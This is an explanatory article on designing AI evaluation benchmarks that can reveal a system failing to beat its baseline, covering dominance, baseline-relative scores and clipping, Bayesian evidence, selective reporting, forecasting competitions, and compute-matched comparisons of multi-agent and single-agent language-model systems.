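# Designing evaluation benchmarks that can report a system failing to beat its baseline

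## What does it mean for a system to fail to beat its baseline?

An evaluation benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with rules for scoring them, that researchers use to measure how well an artificial intelligence (AI) system performs. A score rarely means much by itself. A translation program's score of 62 out of 100 may be impressive or poor, depending on what a plain dictionary lookup would score on the same sentences. Most benchmarks therefore compare the system with a baseline, which may be a simpler method, an earlier version, a person, or nothing at all. Through their choice of tasks, baselines and scoring, designers can make it easy to see when a system fails to beat its baseline or, often without intending to, make that result nearly impossible.

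### The parts of a benchmark

*Agent in a Bottle*, a preprint by Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026), describes a benchmark with most of the usual parts, including three tasks with millions of items each: extracting product attributes from shop listings, judging whether a product fits a shopper's search, and telling human writing from machine writing. The system (the model, agent or method being tested for an advantage) is here a large language model working as an agent, which means it takes many steps, using tools, without human help. The agent has ten hours and five million tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. This is far too little to put every item to the model one by one, so the agent has to find a more efficient method, such as writing a program or training a small model.

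On the benchmark's task of telling human from machine writing, perfect separation scores 1 and an uninformative answer scores 0.5. One of the baselines is a fixed script that uses the same five million tokens without an agent. A cheap model labels a sample of the items, and the script trains two small models on those labels. Of the 60 agent runs, 31 failed to beat this baseline, scoring below the better of the two small models, and the benchmark's design made those failures visible.

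Benchmarks report scores in many different units. *AgentTime* (2026), which tests whether agents can control how long they work, lists the scoring rules of several benchmarks. One gives partial credit between 0 and 1 and counts only a 1 as a full pass. Another has no pass mark and reports the final funds, in dollars, of a company that starts with $200,000.

A benchmark with a pass mark needs a check that decides whether a system reached it, which software testers call an oracle. The oracle in *AutomationBench* (2026), a benchmark of office work across connected apps, checks only the final state of each app, not the steps the agent took to get there. If the task is to send an email and create a sales lead, the oracle checks the sent-mail folder and the lead entries. It also includes conditions that must not hold, so that an agent cannot pass by emailing the whole company to reach the right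 recipient. A test case pairs a situation with an oracle, and a test suite is a collection of test cases.

A policy is the rule, learned or programmed, by which an agent picks an action in each situation. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines it as a function from the past states of the environment and the agent's own past actions to a probability for each possible next action. A language-model agent's policy, unlike a thermostat's, is too complex to write out in full, so testers learn about it only through the situations they try. The paper's baseline is the value that people would get if nobody deployed the agent, and it calls anything below that baseline detrimental. A robot that does nothing except knock over a vase is detrimental because people would have been better off without it.

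### Dominance, and how it differs from a higher average

Suppose a benchmark has several tasks, and write $s_i$ for the system's score on task $i$ and $b_i$ for the baseline's. The system dominates the baseline if $s_i \ge b_i$ on every task and $s_i > b_i$ on at least one. The baseline can dominate the system in the same sense. For many pairs neither holds, as in this invented example:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
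|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | 90 | 80 | 40 | 70 |
| Baseline | 70 | 60 | 55 | 61.7 |
| Difference | +20 | +20 | −15 | +8.3 |

The system leads on average by more than eight points. It does not dominate, because on the third task it trails by 15.

A lead on average, unlike dominance, depends on how the tasks are weighted, so it can hide a loss. An average treats the three tasks as equally important, but a particular user may not. If a share $w$ of someone's work resembles task 3 and the rest resembles the other two, the system's expected advantage is $20(1-w) - 15w$, which turns negative once $w$ exceeds 4/7, or about 57%. That user should keep the baseline. If a system dominates the baseline, the baseline never comes out ahead on any mixture of the same tasks, including workloads that the benchmark's designers did not foresee.

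Real systems seldom dominate their baseline. In the preprint *AgentHPOBench*, Huai, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether twelve language-model agents and three conventional search methods could improve 30 machine-learning experiments by changing hyperparameters, the settings of a training run such as its learning rate. The baseline was each experiment's starting configuration. The tests used a reduced training budget, and the tasks were grouped into seven categories. None of the fifteen systems matched or beat the baseline in all seven. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of them, averaged +0.407 on a scale where 0 matches the baseline, but scored −0.025 on language processing. GLM-5.1 averaged +0.080 but scored −1.000, the lowest possible value, on graph learning.

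Counting wins does not settle whether a system beat its baseline either, because the count can disagree with the average. In the same results, Llama-3.1-8B has a positive average (+0.030) but improved on the baseline in only 44.4% of tasks, while Gemma2-2B improved on it in 55.6% of tasks but has an average slightly below zero, so neither model beat the baseline on both measures.

The same definition works when the entries are different measures of one task, such as quality and cost. On the attribute-extraction task of Sonthalia and colleagues, the agent running on Claude Opus 5 scored 0.461 for about $31. Prompting Opus 5 separately for each listing scored 0.483 on a sample, at an estimated $27,914 for the full workload. The agent's solution lost on quality but cost almost 900 times less, a trade most buyers would take.

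### Five verdicts

A comparison can therefore end in more ways than "won" and "lost".

| Verdict | What the evidence shows | Failure to beat the baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| Better throughout | The system dominates | No |
| Better on some tasks, worse on others | Neither dominates | Yes, if the claim was general superiority |
| Worse throughout | The baseline dominates | Yes |
| About equal | Every difference is smaller than a margin fixed in advance | Yes |
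| Undecided | The results fit a win and a loss alike | Not established |

People argue about whether the mixed verdict counts as a failure. That depends on what the system's developers claimed. In the invented example, the results support "better on average over these three tasks", but they refute "better than the baseline" if a reader takes that to cover task 3, as most readers will. Developers can still get credit for the average improvement if they claim only that and name the task on which the system is worse.

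"About equal" is a positive finding, and it needs a margin below which differences are too small to matter. *AgentTime* gives a simple example, counting a change of less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 as the same score. A system that ties with its baseline has failed to beat it, though a tie may be good news if the system is cheaper or safer.

"Undecided" differs in kind from the other outcomes on the list because it reflects a shortage of evidence. On a benchmark of 20 pass-or-fail tasks, each task is worth five percentage points, so a tie is poor evidence that two methods are within one point of each other. Distinguishing a tie from a shortage of evidence requires statistical tests. An undecided comparison leaves the developer's claim unsupported but doesn't show it to be false, and reporting it as a loss would be as wrong as reporting it as a tie.

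### A score that puts the baseline at zero

Raw scores make losses awkward to spot, since the reader has to look up the baseline for each task. A common remedy is to rescale:

$$r = \frac{s - b}{a - b}$$

Here $s$ is the system's score, $b$ is the baseline's score, and $a$ is the best attainable score, where higher scores are better and $a$ is greater than $b$. The numerator is the system's gain over the baseline, and the denominator is the largest possible gain. A perfect system gets 1, a system that matches the baseline gets 0, and a system that does worse than the baseline gets a negative number, so readers can see the loss without looking up the baseline's score. In the invented example, where the best attainable score is 100, the results for the three tasks are 20/30 = 0.67, 20/40 = 0.50 and −15/45 = −0.33.

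Meteorologists have long used this form, which they call a skill score. It expresses a forecast's gain in accuracy over a reference forecast as a proportion of the gain that a perfect forecast would bring, a definition that *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* credits to a 1985 work by Murphy and Daan. According to JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by specialists in checking forecasts, the usual references are persistence (tomorrow will be like today) and climatology (the long-term average). EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores*, a training text, says that a negative score means the forecast is less accurate than the standard one, and that one might as well use the standard one.

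*The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) traces the idea, which is older than the formula, to 1884, when J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published tornado forecasts that were right 96.6% of the time. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who always predicted "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. Finley had 2,708 correct forecasts out of 2,803, and the constant forecast would have had 2,752. The formula therefore gives Finley a score of (2,708 − 2,752)/(2,803 − 2,752) = −0.86, far below the constant forecast's score of 0.

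Finley's record looks better on two other measures. Gilbert proposed a ratio that subtracts the hits a random forecaster would get. It too can be zero or negative, and for Finley it was +0.216. Finley also forecast 28 of the 51 tornadoes, while the constant forecast would have caught none. If days with tornadoes and days without them count as two tasks, Finley did better than the constant forecast on the first and worse on the second.

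A reader of a baseline-relative score therefore needs to know what level of performance scores zero. Sonthalia and colleagues use the formula above, with the correct labels as $a$ and a trivial answer as $b$. Depending on the task, the trivial answer is an empty string, a label drawn at random, or a confidence of 0.5. All ten of their models have positive averages on this scale. This is compatible with half of the runs losing to a small model, because zero marks an uninformative answer and the small models score well above that. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), which scores agents on designing learning algorithms, defines three reference points per task: an uninformative model, the baseline and the optimum.

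Benchmark designers also have to choose the top of the scale. Huai and colleagues set $a$ at the result reported in the original paper or code repository, which a good agent can exceed. *AI4AI-Bench* uses the metric's theoretical best. For perplexity (a measure of a language model's prediction error), it first takes the logarithm, because equal steps in the raw number do not represent equal progress.

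### Clipping

The formula has no lower limit, so a single task can dominate an average over many when its baseline is already close to the best attainable score. With a baseline of 98 and a maximum of 100, for example, a system that scores 90 gets −4. Designers respond by clipping, which means replacing every value beyond some bound with the bound itself, so their choice of lower bound determines how far below the baseline a reported score can fall.

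Clipping negative rescaled scores to zero hides losses to the baseline. In the invented example, clipping raises the third task's score from −0.33 to 0 and the average of the three rescaled scores from 0.28 to 0.39. If the system scored 0 points on task 3 instead of 40, its raw average would drop to 56.7, below the baseline's 61.7, and its unclipped rescaled average would drop to −0.02, but its clipped average would still be 0.39.

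*DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026, preprint) clips scores in this way. Agents try to improve the published results of 48 machine-learning papers, and the score is the improvement as a percentage of the published figure, with a floor of zero. On one image-recognition task, the published accuracy is 76.72. An agent that lowered it to 70 would have scored −8.8% without the floor, but the benchmark records 0, the same as for an agent that changed nothing. *DeltaML-Bench* states that zero means "parity or failure". The floor is defensible here because a user who already has the published model can discard a worse version, but this reasoning fails if the system replaces the baseline or if nobody checks the result before using it.

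Huai and colleagues did not clip negative scores to zero, so their figures allow a rough test of how much clipping can matter. Random search, which tries settings at random, averaged −0.034 over their 30 tasks, slightly worse than the starting configuration. It beat that configuration in three of the seven categories. If they had set every negative task score to zero, those three categories alone would have raised the average to at least +0.085, and random search would have appeared to beat the baseline.

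They put the bound at −1 instead, which limits the damage from a single task and keeps the sign. But this still hides the size of a large loss. GLM-5.1's −1.000 on graph learning means that on both tasks it fell below the baseline by at least the full distance between the baseline and the reported result, and perhaps by much more. *NatureBench* (2026), which measures coding agents against published scientific results, gives −1.0 to an agent that submits nothing valid, so an agent cannot avoid a loss by not submitting an answer.

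## Why must a benchmark be able to report that result?

When a system scores above its baseline, readers become more confident that it is better than the baseline. How much more confident they should be depends on how often a system with no real advantage would also score above it, and they can't learn that from the score alone.

### What a reported win is worth

A reported win over the baseline is evidence that a system is better only to the extent that better systems win more often than other systems do. On a benchmark where systems can hardly lose, the others win almost as often as the better ones, so a win is very little evidence of superiority.

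Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes this exact:

$$\frac{P(\text{better}\mid\text{win})}{P(\text{not better}\mid\text{win})}=\frac{P(\text{better})}{P(\text{not better})}\times\frac{P(\text{win}\mid\text{better})}{P(\text{win}\mid\text{not better})}$$

The last fraction, called the likelihood ratio, is the factor by which a win should multiply a reader's odds. Suppose the reader starts at even odds, thinking it as likely as not that the system is better, and compare two invented benchmarks:

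| | Lenient benchmark | Discriminating benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a reported win if the system is better | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Chance of a reported win if it is not | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Likelihood ratio of a win | 1.06 | 16 |
| Probability that the system is better, after a win | 0.51 | 0.94 |
| Probability that the system is better, after no win | 0.33 | 0.17 |

A win on the lenient benchmark raises the reader's probability that the system is better from 0.50 to only 0.51, while a win on the discriminating one raises it to 0.94. One in five better systems fails to win on the discriminating benchmark, compared with one in twenty on the lenient one, but a win there is still much stronger evidence because systems with no advantage so rarely get one. Even if all better systems won on the lenient benchmark, instead of 95% of them, a win would raise the probability only to 0.53.

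The figures for the lenient benchmark come from an illustration by Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) in *Phantom Evidence*, a preprint on how generative AI produces false positives in science. In their example, software uses a person's brain activity to reconstruct the picture the person was looking at. If judges are asked whether the reconstruction looks realistic, they will nearly always say yes, because modern image generators produce realistic pictures even when the brain data contribute almost nothing. If the judges must pick out the true picture from 100 candidates, a real reconstruction might succeed with probability 0.9 and a spurious one with probability 0.01, a likelihood ratio of 90. These numbers are assumed, and Kamitani and Shirakawa warn that spurious reconstructions will succeed again if the candidates are badly chosen, for example if all the wrong pictures show a different kind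 of object. The software and its output are the same in both tests, so the difference in evidence comes entirely from the test design.

A benchmark should report losses mainly for systems that are no better than their baselines. A benchmark that decided each comparison by tossing a coin would report losses half the time, but its likelihood ratio would be exactly 1, so its results would provide no evidence about whether a system was better than its baseline.

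### Targets and claims

Designers who build a benchmark to give researchers a target may object that a target makes no claim and so needs no way of refuting one. Kamitani and Shirakawa partly agree, saying that a generated result can be very useful as a tool or a source of hypotheses even if it provides no evidence, provided its authors say they are exploring rather than confirming.

People rarely report a high score without drawing a broader conclusion from it. *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (Qiu, 2026), a single-author preprint, separates three achievements that researchers all call progress: a higher score on a fixed dataset, a better method under stated conditions, and a better solution to the real problem. A benchmark used only as a target just has to register the higher score. But an author who writes that a system "restores dark photographs better" is making a claim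 about the real problem, and needs the score as evidence for it.

Kalaitzidis (2026) goes further in *The Evaluation Trap*, arguing that setting a target already commits the designers to a theory. To build a benchmark for learning, they must decide what learning is, which behaviour is a sign of it, and what its absence would look like. Researchers then optimise their systems for the benchmark, and over time its definition of learning replaces the ability the designers set out to measure. Under the test Kalaitzidis proposes, a benchmark fails if a system without the claimed ability can pass it, or if it cannot single out a system that has the ability. In the terms used above, the first fault gives systems that are not better a high chance of a win, and the second gives systems that are better a low chance.

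The paper applies this test to a 2026 proposal by Dupoux, LeCun and Malik for machines that learn autonomously. One of their measures compares how many trials a system and a human need to learn a new task. Kalaitzidis objects that a system could match the human through enormous prior training, without learning from feedback in the way the proposal describes, and suggests cutting off the feedback to see whether learning suffers. The objection is sound for claims about how a system learns, but the evidence for the wider theory is limited to one audit by one author, with no trial of the proposed criteria on an actual system. The test is also stricter than most comparisons need. If someone claims only that a system outperforms a baseline, and not how, a fair comparison that the baseline could win is enough to test the claim.

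### How losses disappear

The two probabilities in the calculation cover everything that happens before a reader sees a win, including the authors' choice of what to report. Selective reporting can therefore ruin a sound benchmark. Suppose authors try a system on several tasks, against several baselines and with several metrics, and then write up the combination that came out best. If a system with no advantage wins a single comparison with probability $\gamma$, Kamitani and Shirakawa's formula gives the probability that it wins at least one of $m$ independent comparisons:

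$$1-(1-\gamma)^m$$

For the discriminating benchmark, where $\gamma$ is 0.05, the effect is as follows:

| Comparisons tried, best one reported | Chance of a win to report if the system is better | Chance if it is not | Probability that the system is better, after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| 5 | above 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| 10 | above 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| 20 | above 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

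Twenty real comparisons may raise the chance of a false win only as much as five or ten independent ones, because they share a system and often the data. Running many comparisons misleads readers only when some of the results are hidden. In this example, a better system would win about 16 of the 20 comparisons and a system with no advantage would win about one, so a reader who saw all the results could almost certainly tell the two systems apart. Authors can also avoid the problem by committing to the tasks, baselines and metrics before they see any results.

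Kamitani and Shirakawa describe a reanalysis of a published image-reconstruction study in their own field. It found that the original researchers had selected the best-performing examples at several levels, and that the study's main innovations had no discernible advantage over a fair baseline. Kamitani and Shirakawa both took part in the reanalysis, which is a preprint, so it is not independent support for their argument.

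Other losses go unpublished. Qiu argues that short publication cycles and leaderboards favour work that quickly produces a higher score, while a negative result may bring its author little reward even if it matters scientifically. Qiu reasons from incentives and does not count unpublished results, so the argument doesn't establish how large the effect is in AI research.

When losses are missing, a reader sees mostly wins and may also think that a new method has even odds of being better than its baseline. If only one new method in twenty really is better, the starting odds should be 1 to 19, and a win on the discriminating benchmark raises the probability that the method is better to just 0.46.

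### Contests that entrants often lost

Forecasting researchers have long run comparisons that make losses public. In Spyros Makridakis's M competitions, entrants all forecast the same data. The organisers score them alongside simple benchmark methods and publish the results, so an entrant cannot hide a loss.

In the M4 competition, 49 teams submitted valid forecasts for 100,000 series of numbers, according to *Deep Learning and Linear Programming for Automated Ensemble Forecasting and Interpretation* (2022). The main standard of comparison was Comb, a combination of three simple statistical methods. In *The M4 competition* (2020), Makridakis and Petropoulos count sixteen methods more accurate than Comb. If all sixteen were contest entries, about two-thirds of the field failed to beat it. All six entries that used only machine learning lost to Comb. Only one of them beat Naïve 2, which repeats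 the last observed value after adjusting for the season, according to *The M4 Competition* (2018), an earlier paper with the initial results.

The M5 competition was much larger. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports that 5,507 teams forecast four weeks of product sales at Walmart stores. The organisers ran 24 benchmark methods, including the naive forecast, which repeats the last observed value, and exponential smoothing, which averages past sales with more weight on recent days. In M6, a later contest in finance, teams submitted forecasts and investment portfolios, and *The M6 forecasting competition* (2023) gives results for 163 teams.

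| Contest | Simple benchmark | Share of entries that failed to beat it |
|---|---|---|
| M4 | Comb | about 67% |
| M5 | Naive forecast | 51.6% |
| M5 | Seasonal naive forecast | 64.2% |
| M5 | Exponential smoothing, the best of the 24 | 92.5% |
| M6 | Benchmark forecasts | 76.7% |
| M6 | Benchmark portfolio | 71.2% |

Only 11 of the 163 M6 teams, or 6.7%, beat the benchmark on both forecasts and investments.

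The M5 figures probably overstate how often a serious method loses, because most teams submitted only once and more than half stopped before the organisers released the last four weeks of data that entrants could use. 415 teams beat the exponential smoothing baseline, five of them by more than 20%.

M5 also shows how choosing submissions after the fact can raise the share of teams that beat a baseline. The final ranking counted one set of forecasts per team, and teams could not see their scores on the test data before the contest closed. If the organisers had instead counted each team's best submission in hindsight, the share beating exponential smoothing would have risen from 7.5% to 12.2%, and the share beating the naive forecast from 48.4% to 63.7%, without any forecasting method becoming more accurate.

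A win is easier to believe when similar methods have lost before. In 1979 Makridakis and Hibon found the simple Naïve 2 method to be 1.4% more accurate than Box–Jenkins, then the most popular approach among statisticians, and the first two M competitions had similar results. When a complex hybrid of statistics and machine learning won M4, with errors 9.4% lower than those of the Comb baseline, the organisers accepted that complex methods could be clearly better than simple ones. Decades of comparisons had favoured simple methods, so nobody could dismiss the win as the result such contests always produce.

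Making a benchmark harder makes a win stronger evidence only if it takes away a larger share of wins from systems with no advantage than from better ones. The choice of baseline matters even when difficulty is unchanged. M5 entrants all faced the same sales data and scoring, yet their failure rate ranges from 52% to 92% depending on which benchmark method they are compared with. Harder tasks can lower the baseline's score along with the system's. If both end up near zero, most comparisons are ties, and wins become rare for good and bad systems alike. Suppose harder tasks cut the chance of a win on the lenient benchmark from 0.95 to 0.19 for a better system and from 0.90 to 0.18 for one with no advantage. The likelihood ratio is still 1.06, so a win is still weak evidence that the system is better.

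### Why authors would risk a loss

The most practical objection is that authors have no reason to build a benchmark on which their system may fail to beat its baseline. Qiu's account of incentives supports this objection. If reviewers and leaderboards reward high scores, it is rational for authors to choose a benchmark that is likely to produce them.

The invented benchmarks show when that reasoning fails. Suppose readers know how each benchmark behaves and start at even odds that an author's system is better than its baseline. If the system really is better, the probability they give to that after seeing the result, averaged over wins and losses, is 0.79 on the discriminating benchmark and 0.50 on the lenient one. If the system is not better, the averages are 0.21 and 0.50. Using a benchmark that the system could lose on therefore helps the author if the system is better and hurts the author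 if it is not.

All of this depends on readers discounting easy wins. If they treat every win alike, the lenient benchmark is better for both authors, because it raises the good system's chance of a win from 80% to 95% and the poor system's from 5% to 90%. Kamitani and Shirakawa see the same problem with disclosure, since an author who honestly reports how many analyses were run may fare worse in review than a competitor who does not. They want journals to adopt policies that stop reviewers from holding such disclosure against authors.

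Authors also don't have to build their own tests. *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018) tested machine-learning forecasters from the academic literature on 1,045 monthly series from an earlier M competition. Simple statistical methods were more accurate on both measures and at every forecast horizon. The paper calls for large, open competitions, in which the people who propose a method do not also choose the test.

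## Which baseline should the system face, and on what budget?

The M5 contest showed that whether a system wins can depend on which baseline it is compared with. Each baseline tests a different claim, so designers have to decide first which claim they want to test. They also have to decide how much computation the baseline may use, because a system that uses ten times as much may lead only because of the extra computation.

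### Five kinds of baseline

| Baseline | What a win supports | What a win leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Null agent, with no relevant ability | Reaching the score takes some ability | Whether a simple program would do as well |
| Simple method | The system's extra complexity improves the result | Which part of the system is responsible |
| The system with one part removed | That part helps, given all the others | Whether the whole system is any good |
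| Strongest rival | The system is the best available for these tasks | Whether the lead comes from better design or higher spending |
| A person working without the system | People work better or faster with it | Whether another system would help them more |

The same score can beat one baseline and lose badly to another. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a single-author preprint, gives an example from multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents read and answer one another's messages. Five agents, all running on the small model Llama 3.1 8B, must pick the best of four candidates. They share some evidence that favours a wrong candidate, but each also has some private evidence that favours the right one, so they can find the answer by pooling what they know. After debating, they were right on 18.2% of 200 problems.

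| Baseline | Its accuracy | Debate's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| A vote over 30 answers from agents that do not communicate, at nearly the same token cost | 1.0% | +17.2 |
| The same debate, with messages taken from other problems | 24.8% | −6.5 |
| Guessing at random (a null agent) | 25.0% | −6.8 |
| One agent that sees all the evidence | 92.5% | −74.3 |

Someone who reported only the first row could claim that communication adds 17 points. But voting does very badly here because most agents start out favouring the wrong candidate, and the debate scored below random guessing. One agent with all the evidence solved nearly every problem using about 3% of the debate's tokens, though that baseline is relevant only if someone is free to show one agent everything. The second row comes close to removing only the content of the messages, but those debates used about 50% more tokens, so the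 comparison isn't exact.

Removing one part at a time can also mislead when two parts do the same job. Taking out either one changes little, so both look useless even if the system needs one of them.

How the strongest rival performs depends heavily on how well the researchers set it up. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers at the software company ServiceNow, compares three ways for a language model to operate business software: writing code in a terminal, clicking through a web browser, and calling ready-made tools from a catalogue. On ServiceNow's own platform, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the terminal agent completed 73.6% of tasks and the tool-calling agent 11.5%. But the researchers gave the tool-calling agent public catalogues without adding to them, and many tasks needed an action that the catalogue lacked.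 An agent asked to order an iPad, for example, had no tool for placing orders. As Bechard and colleagues acknowledge, the result is evidence against those catalogues more than against tool-calling agents in general.

The browser agent did much better against the terminal agent. Over all three platforms, the terminal agent scored within 1.2 points of it with three of the four models and 8.6 points higher with the fourth, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The terminal agent cost less than half as much with every model. On the GitLab platform, the browser agent scored higher with all four models.

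### Matching the budget, step by step

A team of agents calls its model many times, and extra calls help even if the agents never communicate. The simplest way to use extra calls is to ask one model the same question several times and take the most common answer, which researchers call majority voting or self-consistency. Comparing a team with a single call therefore mixes the benefit of communication with the benefit of more attempts.

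Sajjadi Mohammadabadi separates the two with results that Choi, Zhu and Li published in 2025, averaged over 14 pairs of models and benchmarks. A single call was right 67.0% of the time and a debate among five agents 71.5%, so debate seems to add 4.5 points. A majority vote over the five agents' opening answers, before any debate, was right 74.7% of the time. In percentage points, from unrounded scores:

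$$\underbrace{+4.5}_{\text{debate}\,-\,\text{one call}}=\underbrace{+7.6}_{\text{vote}\,-\,\text{one call}}+\underbrace{(-3.1)}_{\text{debate}\,-\,\text{vote}}$$

More attempts account for the whole gain, and the debate itself made the answers slightly worse.

To match budgets, researchers must first choose which resources to match. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, time, independent samples, and calls to outside tools or checkers. Matching all six is rarely possible because a team of agents and a single agent use them in different proportions. He therefore asks researchers to name the matched resources before they see any results.

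Which resource the budget should limit depends on who will use the results. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers comparing designs can reasonably control for computation, but a company choosing a product should look at the price in dollars. Its example is a chart from the AI company Mistral that used active parameters, the weights a model uses for each token, as a stand-in for cost. By that measure Mixtral 8x7B cost about the same as Llama 2 13B, but in June 2024 one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral.

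The next step is to count everything the team uses, including the tokens its agents spend reading one another. Suppose $K$ agents debate for $T$ rounds, and from the second round on each agent also reads the previous round's messages from the other $K-1$. If $r$ is the answer's share of the tokens in one independent call (question plus answer), the debate costs as much as

$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r$$

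independent answers. Take five agents, three rounds, a question of 800 tokens and answers of 200, so that $r$ is 0.2. The agents make 15 calls at 1,000 tokens each. In each of the last two rounds, all five agents also read four messages of 200 tokens, which adds 8,000. The total is 23,000 tokens, so the matched baseline is a vote over 23 answers. A researcher who matched the number of agents would have allowed it only five.

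Exact matches are hard to achieve, but often unnecessary. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule depends on which side spent more:

| | Baseline spent at least as much as the team | Baseline spent no more than the team |
|---|---|---|
| Team ahead | The team gains over this baseline | Undecided: higher spending may explain the lead |
| Level, or team behind | Undecided: the baseline's higher spending may explain the result | The team has no advantage at its budget |

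The five-way vote in the example from Choi and colleagues falls in the bottom right cell. It stops before the debate begins, so it must use less compute, and it still scored higher. The rule also requires a difference larger than chance would produce. Even if a system beats one matched baseline, a single agent might do better by using the same budget differently.

### How teams did on matched budgets

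Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reread the results of nine published studies with these distinctions in mind. In 474 comparisons, the baseline either took several samples or worked under a named resource limit. The team was no more accurate than the baseline in 74% of these comparisons, and its accuracy was 4.2 points lower on average.

| Baseline | Number of comparisons | Team's average lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
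| One call to a single agent | 358 | −3.2 |
| Several independent samples, with spending not shown to be equal | 360 | −5.1 |
| A named resource matched or capped | 114 | −1.2 |

The rows draw on different studies, so the differences between them do not measure the effect of the baseline alone. A cleaner test uses the 318 cases in which the same team was tested against both a single call and a sampled baseline. Teams beat the single call in 123 of these cases, but in 53 of those 123 they lost to or tied with the sampled baseline. Most of those 53 wins over the single call were small enough to have been due to chance.

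The nine studies are also a poor sample of the field. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counts six of them as sceptical audits, and one study supplies more than a third of all the configurations. The 74% figure therefore can't show how often teams help in general. The group with matched resources, which matters most here, is even less varied, since 96 of its 114 comparisons come from a single study.

That study, *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026), tested four models from three families on questions that require several linked facts, such as where the founder of a certain company was born. The single agent and five kinds of team had the same cap on thinking tokens, which a model writes while reasoning before it answers. Each team split its allowance among its members. This rule slightly favours teams, because the tokens that members read in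 one another's messages don't count.

The accuracies below are averages over the four models and two sets of questions. In the sequential team, each member solves one step and passes the result on.

| Cap on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
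| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The single agent generally leads from 500 tokens up, though its lead over debate shrinks to less than a point at the largest budgets. But with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder set of questions, debate scored higher at every cap from 500 tokens up.

Two systems under the same token cap can use different numbers of tokens. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a cap of 1,000 tokens, the sequential team wrote about twice as much visible reasoning as the single agent but answered fewer questions correctly. By the rule above, the extra reasoning strengthens the case against the team.

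Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical reason to expect this. Write $Y$ for the right answer, $C$ for everything the single agent can see, and $M$ for the messages that team members write after reading $C$. Messages derived from $C$ cannot contain more information about the answer than $C$ does:

$$I(Y;C)\ge I(Y;M)$$

Here $I$ measures how much information one quantity gives about another. An ideal reader of $C$ therefore does at least as well as an ideal reader of $M$. Real models are not ideal readers, so the theorem does not determine whether a team will do better in practice.

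The preprint *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, by Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026), matches budgets by number of model calls instead of tokens. Its team has a planner that sets goals, an executor that acts and a critic that suggests corrections, all running on one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. An automatic search improves their prompts by having the model study earlier attempts and rewrite its instructions. The single agent is the executor alone, with its prompt improved by the same search and about the same total number of calls.

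On 134 household tasks in a text-based simulator, the team succeeded in 76.9% and the single agent in 75.4%, a difference of 1.5 percentage points. The team solved nine tasks that the single agent failed, and the single agent solved seven that the team failed. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 80% of the time ($p$ = 0.80).

The design does not fully support the title's claim, because the budgets were equal only while the prompts were being improved. In the final test, the team did slightly better than the single agent but made 1.8 times as many calls per task (32.2 against 18.0), which the rule above counts as undecided. A rough 95% interval for the team's lead, calculated from the nine and seven tasks, runs from about −4 to +7 points, so a useful advantage remains possible. The extra roles' behavior during the test is stronger evidence against them.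 The planner spoke 537 times and changed the executor's next action 75 times. The search also found no wording that helped the planner or the critic, and left both prompts empty.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment measured total tokens on 250 exam questions with Llama 3.1 8B. Debate scored 56.7% using 19,571 tokens per question, and a vote over 16 answers scored 58.1% using 13,982. The interval for debate's score minus the vote's runs from −6.5 to +3.5 points.

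### Does an equal budget handicap teams?

Defenders of teams can object that an equal budget is unfair to teams. A team has to divide its budget, so each member may get too little to do its job. With a cap of 1,000 thinking tokens, each of four team members gets 250. In the household study, the team's budget covered only 64 practice attempts while its prompts were being improved, compared with 132 for the single agent.

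The best reply is to test both budget rules. Dylan and colleagues repeated the comparison with an equal number of practice attempts, which let the team use two to three times as many calls as the single agent. The team and the single agent both scored 73.9%. The single agent had scored 75.4% under the other rule, and this 1.5-point difference is as large as the team's earlier lead, which is another reason to treat that lead as noise.

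Researchers can also raise the budget until splitting it no longer handicaps the team. At 10,000 thinking tokens, each member of a four-member team gets 2,500, more than the single agent needed to come close to its best average. The best team average at that cap was 42.3%, against 42.6% for the single agent. This suggests that divided budgets explain part of the teams' deficit at the smaller caps, and that teams match the single agent but don't beat it once the handicap is removed.

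Teams helped under some conditions. The clearest case in Tran and Kiela is the cap of 100 tokens, where debate beat the single agent by eight points on average, though they point out that neither side produced useful reasoning with so few tokens. Teams also did better when the input was badly damaged. Tran and Kiela tested this on one model, Qwen3-30B, with a cap of 1,000 tokens, by replacing part of the text with random words or blanks. The single agent led when 30% of the text was replaced, but the sequential team led at 70%, perhaps because working in steps helped it filter out the noise. The team gained no clear advantage when they deleted text or added irrelevant sentences.

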